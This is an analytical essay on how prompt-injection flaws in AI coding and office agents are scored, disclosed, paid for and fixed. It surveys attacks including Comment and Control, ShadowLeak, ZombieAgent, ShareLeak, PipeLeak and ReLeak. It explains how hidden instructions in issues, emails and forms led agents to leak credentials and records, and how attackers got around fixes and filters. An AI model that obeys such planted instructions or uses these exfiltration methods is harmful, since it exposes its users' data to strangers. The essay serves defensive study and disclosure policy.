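Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes its own scores for many CVEs, seem to use a narrower test. In a comparison of its scores with one CVE issuer's, NVD changed a flaw's complexity rating from high to low because its analyst found no race condition (where an attack must hit a brief moment in the program's timing), no secret specific to the installation and no need to intercept traffic. These conditions don't include randomness in a model's output.

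CVSS 4.0 comes closer to settling the question. Complexity now covers only the defences an attacker must get around, and FIRST explicitly excludes the number of attempts. A separate metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions under which an attack "may succeed only occasionally". An unreliable injection seems to belong there, though FIRST's examples are race conditions and intercepted traffic. A vendor could still argue that training a model to resist injected instructions is a defence, and that getting past it makes the attack complex. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can often reuse it against other users of the same agent, which is hard to reconcile with a high complexity rating.

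Excluding attempts makes sense when retrying is easy. If a stranger can file bug reports that an agent reads automatically, and each has an independent 10% chance of success, then 20 reports give an 88% chance that at least one works, although the project's maintainers might notice well before the twentieth.

### A Claude Code flaw scored at 5.3, 6.0 and 9.1

These disagreements all arose over a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent's tool for fetching web pages treated all of huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models, as approved in advance. An attacker who got instructions into the agent's input could make it request the attacker's files on that site without a permission prompt, and use those requests to send data out. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official CVE record, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-54316 and scores it 6.0 under CVSS 4.0, rating attack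 requirements as present and user interaction as passive.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* compares its own CVSS 3.1 score for the flaw with NVD's. Red Hat, which ships Claude Code inside one of its products, gave a preliminary score of 5.3, based on high complexity, a required user action, and no loss of integrity. NVD gave 9.1, based on low complexity, no user action, and a high loss of integrity. Changing Red Hat's choices to NVD's one after another raises the score to 5.9 with no user action, then to 7.5 with low complexity, and then to 9.1 with a high loss of integrity.

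The integrity rating is the hardest to defend. The CVE record describes data leaving the user's machine but doesn't describe anything being altered. FIRST advises analysts to count only harm they are confident the attacker can achieve. In its example of a server that reveals its administrator's password, FIRST therefore counts only the loss of confidentiality, even though someone might later log in with the password. An attacker who steals a credential from Claude Code may be able to change code with it, depending on the credential.

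Assessors can also disagree about which flaw they are scoring. According to the CVE record, reliable exploitation required a way to get untrusted content into Claude Code's input. A vendor that scores only the fetching tool treats the injection as a precondition, while a finder who has shown an attack from a stranger's message to stolen data will want to score the whole attack. FIRST permits a single score for a chain of flaws, which combines the least restrictive conditions for attack with the most serious harm. It advises analysts to list the separate flaws and their scores beside it. Few readers of a headline about a "critical" agent flaw can tell whether the score covers one flaw or a chain.

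### Comment and Control

GitHub, a code-hosting site, runs automated jobs for software projects through a service called GitHub Actions. A job can start whenever someone opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) or an issue (a bug report or request), and on a public project that person can be a stranger. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack on three AI agents that read this text and had access to the project's credentials (Guan, 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*). Hidden or disguised instructions in the text could make the agents post those credentials where the attacker could read them.

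The attack works only under certain conditions, which affects its severity. When an outsider opens a pull request from their own copy of the code, GitHub by default withholds the project's secrets from the jobs it starts, so an attack through a pull request works only if the project has relaxed that rule. The attack on GitHub's own agent, Copilot, also required a maintainer to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot, although the maintainer couldn't see the instructions hidden in the issue.

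Guan's account and two press reports, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, give the vendors' responses:

| Agent and vendor | Reported rating | First reply | Payment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic | 9.3, raised to 9.4 | Asked whether the attack could reach more sensitive data | $100 | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
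| Gemini CLI Action, Google | None | Not reported; Google later accepted the finding | $1,337 | Added warnings to the agent's standing instructions |
| Copilot Agent, GitHub | None | Closed the report as informative | $500 | No specific fix; said it was exploring further restrictions |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* calls Google's payment undisclosed, but Guan states on his own page that it was $1,337.

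Guan reported the Anthropic flaw in October 2025. When Anthropic asked about more sensitive data, he showed that the attack could also steal access credentials. In November the company raised the flaw's rating by 0.1 and paid him $100. Anthropic also told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and its documentation now advises people to use the tool only on pull requests they trust.

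That advice could affect the score. Under CVSS 3.1, an assessor assumes whatever configuration the attack needs, as long as it is reasonable. FIRST's example of an unreasonable configuration is a non-default setup that the vendor says should never be used. A vendor might therefore lower the severity of a later report by writing a warning, without changing the software. The CVSS 4.0 rule on configurations has no such exception. The warning is also awkward for a tool that reviews code for security problems, because a public project probably needs a review most when it doesn't know the contributor.

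GitHub at first called the Copilot finding a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied by pointing to a filter in GitHub's own program that was meant to keep credentials away from the commands the agent ran. GitHub had evidently intended to prevent this kind of leak, so the leak violated at least an implicit security policy. GitHub reopened the report but, in its final answer, still called the weakness a "previously identified architectural limitation" and described the $500 as a thank-you for a thoughtful submission. Whether GitHub already knew about the weakness might fairly affect the payment, but it doesn't change how much harm the weakness could do.

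Bounties and severity scores measure different things. CVSS leaves out the number of customers affected and the money at stake, while a bounty also depends on whether the vendor considers the finding new, in scope and worth a change. Anthropic's $100 bounty for a flaw scored 9.4 matches the amount its May 2026 rules allow for a report that leads only to new documentation. That may explain the amount, although Anthropic paid it six months before those rules and had also blocked a command. Anthropic's top payment for a broad jailbreak about biological threats is 350 times as large. A low bounty is therefore poor evidence that a flaw is minor, but a finder who gets $100 for a critical flaw may reasonably wonder whether the next one is worth reporting.

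Hyrax reports that vendors also responded differently to another shared weakness, in which an attacker plants a program where a coding agent will run it. GitHub accepted the report on its Copilot command-line tool, paid a bounty and then downgraded the severity to low. OpenAI closed the report on its coding agent, Codex, as "Not Applicable", and Google acknowledged the exposure in Gemini CLI without offering a timeline. AWS fixed the flaw in its Kiro editor and assigned it a CVE with a score of 8.8.

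### Three coding agents at Black Hat

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own code repositories, where the agents were running in their default configurations. This weakens the defence that customers had set up the agents carelessly, because the vendors had set up these agents themselves.

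A prompt injection in a GitHub issue let the attacker use Claude Code to run commands, read files and steal credentials. Anthropic issued several patches during the disclosure and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316, according to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*. The flaw's official record gives it a score of 6.0, while Underhill's headline calls the findings critical. The two descriptions may be compatible, since the record covers the fetching tool and Meged demonstrated a longer attack.

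Google's advisory of 24 April, published as GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), rates a flaw in Gemini CLI 10.0, the maximum under CVSS 3.1. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, as it does on a build server, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded any settings it found there, so a stranger could run commands on the server by putting malicious settings in that folder. Google now requires someone to declare a folder trusted before the agent loads its settings, even though it expected the change to break some customers' automated jobs.

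The score could be so high because, according to Novee (quoted by The Hacker News, 2026), the commands ran before the agent's sandbox had started, so the attack did not depend on whether the model followed the attacker's instructions. The advisory also covers a second weakness that did involve prompt injection. In a mode that approves every action automatically, Gemini CLI did not enforce the customer's list of permitted commands.

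Not all assessors agree on the 10.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 10.0 under CVSS 4.0 but 7.8 under version 3. Google's advisory used version 3.1 to reach 10.0, so the change of version can't explain the gap. Action1's *CVE-2026-12537* lists the lower score with a local attack vector, meaning that the attacker doesn't reach the flaw directly over a network. The score comes to 7.8 if the assessor also judged that the attack requires a user action and that the harm stays within one system. Starting from 10.0, limiting the harm to one system lowers the score to 9.8, requiring a user action lowers it to 8.8, and the local vector lowers it to 7.8.

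Google's answers fit the attack better. FIRST advises assessors to treat a malicious document as a local attack however it reaches the victim, and a settings file resembles a document. But that advice covers files a person has to download or open, and nobody opens files on an automated build server. Google's answers, and Anthropic's decision to raise Guan's score of 9.3, also make it harder to believe that vendors always play down their own flaws.

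OpenAI's Codex reads standing instructions from a project file called AGENTS.md. Meged found that an attacker could get instructions into this file at one stage of an automated job, and that Codex would follow them at later stages. OpenAI assigned no CVE and held that Codex had worked as designed. This position has some merit, because Codex is supposed to follow that file, and the mistake was letting one stage write to a file that the next would trust. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. According to Underhill, the researchers warned that other organisations with similar multi-stage jobs may still be exposed.

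### What users lose without an identifier

When Guan published his findings in April, none of the three vendors had issued a CVE or a public advisory for them. Lyons quotes him as knowing "for sure" that some users were pinned to a vulnerable version. Pinning means setting an automated job to keep using one chosen release, which careful teams often do so that a bad update can't reach them unnoticed. These teams need to be told when to upgrade. Without a CVE, their scanning software won't flag the old release, as The Next Web points out, and without an advisory, their security staff have nothing to track.

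A missing identifier can matter more to a company than a disputed score. FIRST mentions the payment-card industry's rule that merchants must show none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or higher. Red Hat's 5.3 and NVD's 9.1 for the Claude Code flaw are both above 4.0, but a flaw with no identifier and no score may never come up in the check.

Because that flaw had an identifier, customers of another company could also find out that they were affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) records that OpenShift Dev Spaces, a Red Hat product for programmers, included Claude Code 2.1.138, while the fix arrived in 2.1.163. The entry marks the repair as deferred, so Red Hat's customers were still waiting for it.

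Other users of Claude Code had less information. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that the agent's GitHub Action, which runs it in automated jobs, could expose a project's secrets when it read untrusted content. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security described a way around the check that normally lets only people with write access to a project start the agent. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* reports that neither finding received a CVE, and advises users to update both Claude Code and the GitHub Action because updating only one leaves part of the attack open. Users who saw a new release of one component had no shared identifier linking it to the other.

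Google's case falls in between. The April advisory listed the affected and patched versions of Gemini CLI and had its own identifier in GitHub's database, so tools that read the database could warn people. The CVE followed two months later, on 24 June, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026). Google's GitHub Action downloads the newest Gemini CLI by default, so the delay mattered mainly to customers who had chosen to stay on a specific version and relied on tools that look only for CVEs.

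None of the three vendors answered Lyons's questions about the missing notices, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they told the finders. Anthropic said it had not designed its review tool to withstand prompt injection, GitHub said it already knew about the limitation, and OpenAI said the Codex behaviour was intended. The Next Web suggests that, more generally, vendors have no established way to disclose model behaviour they can only partly prevent. A CVE record usually identifies a fixed version, and a vendor may hesitate to name one if a reworded attack might get past the fix.

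The worry about the word "fixed" is reasonable, but a vendor could still publish an advisory describing the remedy as partial. The case for a CVE is weaker for Copilot's agent, because GitHub runs it on its own servers and customers have no old version to replace. They might still want to know about the flaw, since Guan advises them to check issues they had already assigned to Copilot for hidden text. Some users of Anthropic's review tool didn't have the published change, so it's hard to see how silence about the flaw helped users.

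### Scoring systems for AI

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System for agents. An early version, 0.5, averaged the CVSS score with a second score out of ten. The agent received up to one point on the second score for each of ten properties, such as its autonomy, access to tools and unpredictability. OWASP then adjusted the average for evidence that attackers were using the flaw.

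If Red Hat and NVD had both given Claude Code 6 out of 10 on the second score, their totals for CVE-2026-54316 before the final adjustment would have been 5.65 and 7.55. The gap would have shrunk from 3.8 points to 1.9, but only because averaging two scores with the same number halves the difference between them. The two organisations would still disagree about the user's action, the complexity and the loss of integrity, and they could also disagree about the ten answers behind the second score. Most of those answers describe the agent and not the flaw, so they would add about as much to the total for a trivial bug in a powerful agent as for a serious one.

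Adding metrics for agents to CVSS 3.1 would be a smaller change and might do more good. FIRST already has a standard method for extending CVSS to a particular field, such as privacy or car safety, while keeping the official metrics. One new metric could record how often the attack worked and in how many trials, and another could record whether a stranger's message was enough to start the agent. An assessor could then write "30 of 100 trials, started automatically" beside the score, and a reader who disagreed with the choice of high or low complexity could recalculate the score.

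Even that would have helped only where both sides agreed there was a flaw to score. Anthropic had already settled on 9.4 for the flaw in its review tool, and the complaints were about the payment and the missing advisory. For Codex, OpenAI and the finder disagreed about whether the agent had a flaw at all.

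## What counts as a fix for an AI agent?

A vendor and a finder can agree that an agent has a flaw, and even agree on its score, and still disagree about whether the vendor has fixed it. Often they mean different things by "fixed". Suppose a finder shows that an email with hidden instructions makes an AI assistant send its user's home address to a stranger's website. The vendor changes something and closes the report. One could judge the change by any of three standards:

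- Under the instance standard, the email in the report no longer works.
- Under the variant standard, reworded versions of the email fail too, and so do other routes to the same harm through the same weakness.
- Under the class standard, no text that a stranger can get the assistant to read will make it give away private data.

In ordinary software, one repair often meets all three, as the added permission check did in the note-taking program, so people rarely have to say which they mean. With an agent, a vendor can stop the one email without changing the model's general tendency to follow instructions in whatever it reads.

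Many disputes over fixes arise without either side being dishonest. The vendor's staff have a ticket with one email in it, and they close the ticket when that email stops working. The finder usually sees the email as one example of a wider problem. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a security company's account of an attack on ChatGPT, prints one attack email and adds that many variations would have worked as well.

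The class standard has its own problem, because someone has to decide how wide the class is. Goodin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* that AI developers have found no reliable way for a model to tell its user's instructions from a stranger's. A finder who asks a vendor to end all prompt injection is therefore asking for something no vendor can currently supply. But the vendor could quickly close a narrower class, such as emails that make the assistant open a web page, by removing the browsing tool.

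### What each remedy removes

The table lists the main remedies, roughly in order of how much they remove.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the documentation | Nothing, since the product stays the same | The reported attack, on anyone who misses the warning or can't follow it |
| Blocking the reported input | That exact text fails | The same request in other words |
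| Classifier (a separate program that looks for hostile text) | Nothing for certain, though fewer attacks succeed | Attacks that it misses, or that it flags and nothing stops |
| Retraining the model | Nothing for certain, though the model refuses more often | Wordings that still persuade the model |
| User confirmation | The agent can't take certain actions until a person agrees | Actions that need no confirmation, and mistaken approvals |
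| Closing an exit for data | Data can't leave that way | Other exits, and harm that needs no exit, such as deleted files |
| Cutting permissions | The agent can't misuse access it no longer has | Misuse of the access that remains |
| Redesigning the flow of untrusted data | A stranger's text can't set off the protected actions, if the separation is complete | Wrong answers, and paths the designers overlooked |

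A warning meets none of the three standards. Anthropic's advice to use its code-review tool only on trusted pull requests may be good, but it leaves prevention to the customer.

Blocked phrases, classifiers and retraining all try to keep the model from obeying hostile text, but attackers can keep rewording the text. Microsoft's experience with classifiers is an example. In 2025 the security company Aim reported EchoLeak, an attack that took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attack began by getting past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection (Willison, 2025). *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published for Cato Networks on 3 December 2026, described three more attacks on the same product. All three also got past those defences, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026).

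Training is just as hard to rely on. While developing its attack on ChatGPT, Radware noticed that the same restrictions stopped the agent only some of the time, so a refusal in one run didn't mean the agent would refuse in the next.

Confirmation is more reliable because the harness enforces it. The agent can't send the email until somebody approves it, however persuasive the hidden text is. But confirmation covers only the actions for which the vendor chose to require it, and an action that seems harmless can still leak data. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how Copilot Cowork let an agent send messages to its own user's inbox without approval. The inbox displayed images from outside websites, so opening such a message could pass data to an attacker. Users may also approve an action out of habit or because of false information, as with the coding agent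 whose prompt named the wrong file.

An exit is any way for data to leave, such as an email, a link, or the address of an image that a browser fetches automatically. If the agent has no way to contact a stranger's website, no prompt can make it send data there. Closing a single step can stop a reported attack. SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot Enterprise, combined instructions carried in a link, a timing bug, and a server that an outsider could cause to make web requests. Computing's *SearchLeak attack turns Copilot Enterprise into an insider threat* quotes its finders as writing that "each link in the chain is necessary". Microsoft could therefore have met the instance standard by repairing any one of the three, but the other two would have remained available for other attacks.

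Cutting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do, however the model behaves. In September 2026 the security company Zenity published SalesBleed, an attack on agents that work with customer records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity asked for company names and deal sizes in its demonstration, but could have asked for anything the agent's search tool could reach. Removing the search tool would stop attackers from using the agent to look up customers, but vendors are reluctant to go this far because sales staff would lose the same function.

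A redesign tries to remove the danger while keeping the tool. In *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (VentureBeat, 2026), Naor Paz, chief executive of the start-up Capsule Security, says that attackers can exploit an agent if it can read private data, takes in text from strangers and also has a way to send information out. A designer might have one model read strangers' mail and return only a date or a yes or no, while a second model, which never sees the mail, operates the tools. The first model might still report the wrong date, but the text of the mail never reaches anything that can send a file. Complete separation of this kind can meet the class standard for the actions it protects.

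The order in the table is only rough. A strict rule about where an agent can send data may protect users better than a partly implemented separation.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that spends up to half an hour reading websites and, if the user connects them, email and files. In June 2025, Radware found that instructions hidden in an email could make Deep Research look up an employee's name and address in the mailbox and then open a web address with those details attached. Whoever ran the website could then read the details in its logs. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer would have seen nothing unusual on its own network. Radware named the attack ShadowLeak and reports a 100% success rate "in repeated tests", but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

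Radware reported the attack on 18 June through Bugcrowd. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. According to Goodin, the fix restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, without adding anything.

This fix was much better than blocking a phrase because it stopped every version of the email that relied on attaching data to an address. It met the instance standard and partly met the variant standard. On 26 September, 23 days after OpenAI had marked the first report as resolved, Radware reported a way around the fix. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the new attack, in which the attacker supplied a set of complete addresses in advance and the agent's choice of which to open conveyed the stolen text. ChatGPT followed the new rule because it never altered an address.

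The rule could not hold because whenever an agent chooses between two pages on a stranger's website, the stranger learns one bit of information, and more choices can reveal a longer secret. Restricting the form of the addresses can't prevent this leak while the agent can still visit the site and decide where to go next.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December, 81 days after the report. According to Goodin, ChatGPT now won't open a link from an email unless the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat. This rule restricts where links can lead, so it fits the weakness better. How well it works depends on how hard it is for an attacker to get a website into the index, and on whether OpenAI applies the same rule to links in shared documents, support tickets and chat messages, where Radware says an attacker could also leave instructions.

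The second report also describes a redesign that OpenAI had only half completed. ChatGPT has a memory, which stores facts about the user between chats, and connectors, which link it to services such as Gmail. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, which would stop text in a stranger's email from being saved to the memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and a connector afterwards. A file that the user shared could therefore plant instructions in the memory, and ChatGPT would read them in later chats before opening the mailbox, so the attack could continue long after the user had shared the file.

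Goodin says OpenAI's fix blocked ShadowLeak, so it repaired the reported instance. It fails the variant standard, because Radware's ZombieAgent attack caused the same harm by nearly the same means. The two reports cover slightly different products, since ShadowLeak concerned Deep Research and ZombieAgent concerned ChatGPT with connectors more generally. Radware also used both posts to recruit customers for its own agent-protection product, so it had a reason to stress the failure. But Bugcrowd reproduced the second attack and OpenAI changed the product again, so the bypass is hardly in doubt.

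### ShareLeak, and what "anyway" meant

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. In November 2025 Capsule Security found that a stranger could type instructions into the comments field of a public form, and that an agent handling the form would treat them as its own standing instructions. In Capsule's tests the agent collected customer data from SharePoint, where companies store lists and documents, and emailed it to an outside address. Capsule called the attack ShareLeak. Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December, patched it on 15 January 2026 and assigned it CVE-2026-21520, with a severity score of 7.5. Capsule published its findings on 15 April.

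VentureBeat reported that data left during Capsule's testing even though Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the request as suspicious. A filter meant to catch leaks did not stop it, because the agent sent the email through an ordinary Outlook action that the system treated as authorised. The article does not say that the patch failed, but its headline suggests so by saying that Microsoft patched the flaw and the data left "anyway". Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reported that the patch had failed, under a subheading saying it "didn't hold".

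Other details also point to a leak before the patch. VentureBeat advises customers to check their records for signs of an attack between 24 November and 15 January, which would be an odd range if the flaw was still open in April. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Microsoft made the repair internally and customers had nothing to install. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) also treats the flaw as closed. None of these accounts describes a test after 15 January. On this evidence, Capsule demonstrated data loss before the patch, and the claim that the patch failed comes from a misreading.

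The patch may still have met only the instance standard. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), classes the flaw as command injection, in which a program fails to neutralise special elements in its input. In ordinary command injection those elements are characters such as semicolons, which a programmer can list, but nobody can list every English phrase that might act as an instruction. If Microsoft only cleaned up the text from the form, a reworded comment might still work. If it kept the form's text apart from the agent's standing instructions, a reworded comment should be less likely to work, though the model would still read both.

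### PipeLeak and the search for another exit

Capsule published PipeLeak, a parallel attack on Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce. The attacker submitted instructions through a public form for prospective customers. When an employee later asked the agent to look at the new entry, the agent emailed customer records to an outsider. Paz told VentureBeat that Capsule had found no limit on how many records the agent would send.

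CSO Online reports that Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the exfiltration method "configuration-specific", because customers could already require human approval of the agent's actions. Capsule replied that the defaults were insecure. According to Claw Times, a Salesforce spokesperson said after VentureBeat's article appeared that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation by default when an agent sends email.

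In the quoted phrase, the vendor promises only to meet the instance standard. Many customers will probably read it as a general repair, but that would be their own mistake. The new default protects against more than the phrase suggests. It applies whatever text the form contains, so it covers every variant that ends with the agent sending an email, as long as the employee notices that something is wrong before approving.

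Paz objected to relying on human approval, telling VentureBeat, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent." That is a fair objection to approving everything, but Salesforce's default applies to email, one of the few actions that can send records outside the company. Capsule also sells the alternative, software that checks an agent's actions automatically, and it timed the disclosure to coincide with its public launch and a $7 million funding round.

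PipeLeak is more troubling as one of a series of attacks on Agentforce. Salesforce had already repaired Agentforce after ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack through the same kind of form, demonstrated by the security company Noma (The Hacker News, *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak*, 2025). ForcedLeak sent data out in the address of an image. Salesforce's list of trusted websites still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, and the researchers registered it, as Willison recounts. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control called Trusted URLs, which limits the web addresses an agent can produce. PipeLeak avoided this control by using email, and SalesBleed later avoided it by using lookups in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Microsoft 365 Copilot has a similar history.

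| Attack and date of publication | Product | Way in | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Agentforce | Public form | Image address on a lapsed domain |
| PipeLeak, April 2026 | Agentforce | Public form | Email |
| SalesBleed, September 2026 | Agentforce | Public form | DNS lookup |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Web address containing the data |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image request by a Microsoft server, automatic processing of a generated file, or Copilot's code interpreter |

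In each product, finders kept discovering new exits for data through the same way in. The vendors can fairly say they closed the exits they heard about. Salesforce fixed the one behind SalesBleed on 18 August, after a report in June, and Microsoft patched two of the three ReLeak exits on 11 and 15 November, by Cato's timeline. Each repair may have met the variant standard for its own exit, but none met the class standard, which requires that a stranger's form or email be unable to make the agent leak records at all.

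ReLeak also suggests why vendors miss some of the ways data can get out. Microsoft's rule about images applied to the user's browser, but a Microsoft server made a separate request that the rule didn't cover. When Copilot saved a file, something in the background contacted the addresses inside it between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, with no user involved. Cato thought this was probably an automatic check of the links. Microsoft describes the interpreter, which runs code for Copilot, as cut off from the internet, but Cato watched it send data out. Tamilselvan sensibly concludes that a control in one component can't govern another's traffic. A network rule that blocks every destination not on a short list would cover all the components behind it, including any whose traffic nobody had thought about.

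### Flaws that a vendor can close and check

Some agent flaws don't lead to this kind of series. In June 2026 Zenity reported AgentForger, a flaw in the part of ChatGPT where employees build agents for their workplace. The page accepted opening instructions from the link used to reach it and carried them out automatically. A logged-in employee who clicked an attacker's link could therefore unknowingly create an agent that would use the employee's connected accounts and take instructions from the attacker by email. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* identifies this as cross-site request forgery, an old kind of web bug in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser do something the user didn't ask for.

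Zenity reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and had fixed the flaw by 8 June. It didn't need to train a model to fix it. If the page stops acting on instructions from a link until the user agrees, the wording of the instructions no longer matters. The finder can check the repair by clicking the link once and seeing whether an agent appears, and OpenAI's developers can read the code to see whether any other link would have the same effect. If the class of flaw is defined as "links that create agents without the user's consent", one change can meet all three standards.

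The repair does not protect an agent that the employee created on purpose and that later reads a hostile email. AgentForger was fixed in four days and ZombieAgent in 81, but the difficulty of the repair does not fully explain the difference. Bugcrowd had reproduced ZombieAgent by 30 September, and nearly a month later it contacted OpenAI again because Radware had asked for an update.

Microsoft's disputed patch for CVE-2026-25592, a flaw in its Semantic Kernel toolkit for building agents, is harder to classify. PT Security's *Bypassing the CVE-2026-25592 Patch in Microsoft Semantic Kernel* (2026), a notice dated 6 May, summarises research reporting that attackers can still run commands on the computer that hosts the agent. It lists six independent bypasses, affecting Semantic Kernel 1.47.0 to 1.48.0 and Microsoft's Agent Framework 1.0. Microsoft does not appear to have responded publicly.

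The claim is at least easy to test. The weaknesses it lists include path traversal (a file path that leads outside the permitted folder) and code injection, both old kinds of bug that usually behave the same way every time. A tester could install the named versions, run the six demonstrations and see whether files change where they shouldn't. The notice doesn't give the version in which Microsoft introduced the patch, so the tester should first confirm that 1.47.0 and 1.48.0 contain it, because a successful attack on an unpatched version wouldn't show that the patch is inadequate.

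If the bypasses work on patched software, Microsoft met the instance standard at best. According to the research, the underlying problem is that the toolkit treats a model's output as a command to execute. On that view, closing six paths would still leave the toolkit open to a seventh, and checking every command at the point where it runs would be a better fix. Microsoft might answer, as Anthropic did about MCP, that the programmers who use the toolkit are responsible for deciding which commands to allow, but so far only the researchers have given their account.

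### Is it worth reporting every successful injection?

Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, argues in his mbgsec blog post *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that private reporting is the wrong response to most prompt injections. He says prompt injection can't be fixed, so a vendor who receives a report can only block that prompt, and another one will turn up, often on the same day. When the vendor calls the problem fixed, he argues, customers relax and stop asking how much the agent could do if a stranger took control of it, even though the answer determines their risk.

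On this account, an injection demonstrates a design choice that every vendor makes, which is how much risk to accept for a more powerful agent. Customers can't judge that choice without seeing examples of what goes wrong, so Bargury would treat injections like malware. When a new virus appears, security companies publish its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, so that everyone can block it. They don't report it privately to Microsoft as a vulnerability in Windows, and nobody considers blocking it a fix for malware in general. He would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can correct.

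The usual reply is that blocking known attacks still makes attackers work harder, and Radware's own research supports this. Its first emails contained a direct request for the data, which Deep Research refused. Disguising the request as a legitimate one also failed. Later versions worked some of the time, and the attack became reliable only after several more changes. An attacker with less patience or skill might have given up. After OpenAI's fix, Radware had to find another method, though Goodin describes the effort as modest.

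How much protection a filter gives depends on the attacker. One that stops 99 of every 100 attempts does little to stop someone who sends millions of spam messages, but it helps more when the attacker gets only a few tries at a particular victim. Filters help most against people who copy a published attack without understanding it, since they have nothing else to try. They will be less effective against someone who studies the filter and adapts.

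The reply doesn't really refute Bargury, because antivirus companies block known malware too. He objects mainly to the word "fixed" and to the secrecy. A vendor could block the reported prompt the same day and tell customers that it has blocked one example of a problem it can't yet solve. Pascal Geenens, a vice-president at Radware, similarly told Goodin that such guardrails are "a quick fix to stop a specific attack".

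The comparison with malware is weaker when it comes to publication. A hash lets defenders recognise a virus without showing anyone how to build it, but the text of a prompt injection is the attack itself, and anyone can copy it. When an agent runs on the vendor's servers, usually only the vendor can block that text before it reaches the model, so publishing it may help attackers sooner than it helps customers. That is a reason to give the vendor at least a short warning before publishing an attack, even if blocking it is all the vendor can do.

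Zenity's own conduct fits Bargury's exception. It reported both AgentForger and SalesBleed privately, and in each case the vendor had a faulty control to repair. But an outside finder often can't tell which kind of report they have. ShadowLeak began with one persuasive email, which is the kind of thing Bargury would publish. It also showed that Deep Research would send data to any website, an architectural decision that OpenAI could change.

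## How is a retest after a vendor's fix reported?

Most finders report a retest in a single line of the timeline at the end of a blog post. When the flaw is in an agent, that line rarely has enough detail for readers to tell whether the vendor has stopped one input, its variants or the whole class of attack. In 2025, a disagreement about Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, was largely about a few words used to report a retest.

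### Brave's tests of Comet

Brave, which makes a rival browser, looked at other companies' products for comparison while developing its own agent, Leo. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes what Brave found in Comet. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, Comet passed part of the page to its language model without separating the page's words from the user's. In Brave's demonstration, a hidden comment on Reddit made Comet look up the user's email address, fetch a one-time login code from the user's Gmail and post both as a reply to the comment. The comment's writer could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

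Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. By 27 July Perplexity had acknowledged it and made a first fix. On 28 July Brave tested again, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. Brave's timeline has no further entry until 11 August, when Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication. On 13 August Brave ran a final test, which "confirmed the vulnerability appears to be patched". Brave published on 20 August, 26 days after the report.

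The timeline doesn't include a second fix. Perplexity probably changed Comet again between 28 July and 13 August, but the agent may simply have resisted the attack on the day of the final test.

After publishing, Brave tested again and added a note to the last entry, saying that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here" and that Brave had reported the problem again. The note is undated, but Willison (2025) mentioned it in *Agentic Browser Security* on 25 August, so Brave must have added it within five days of publishing.

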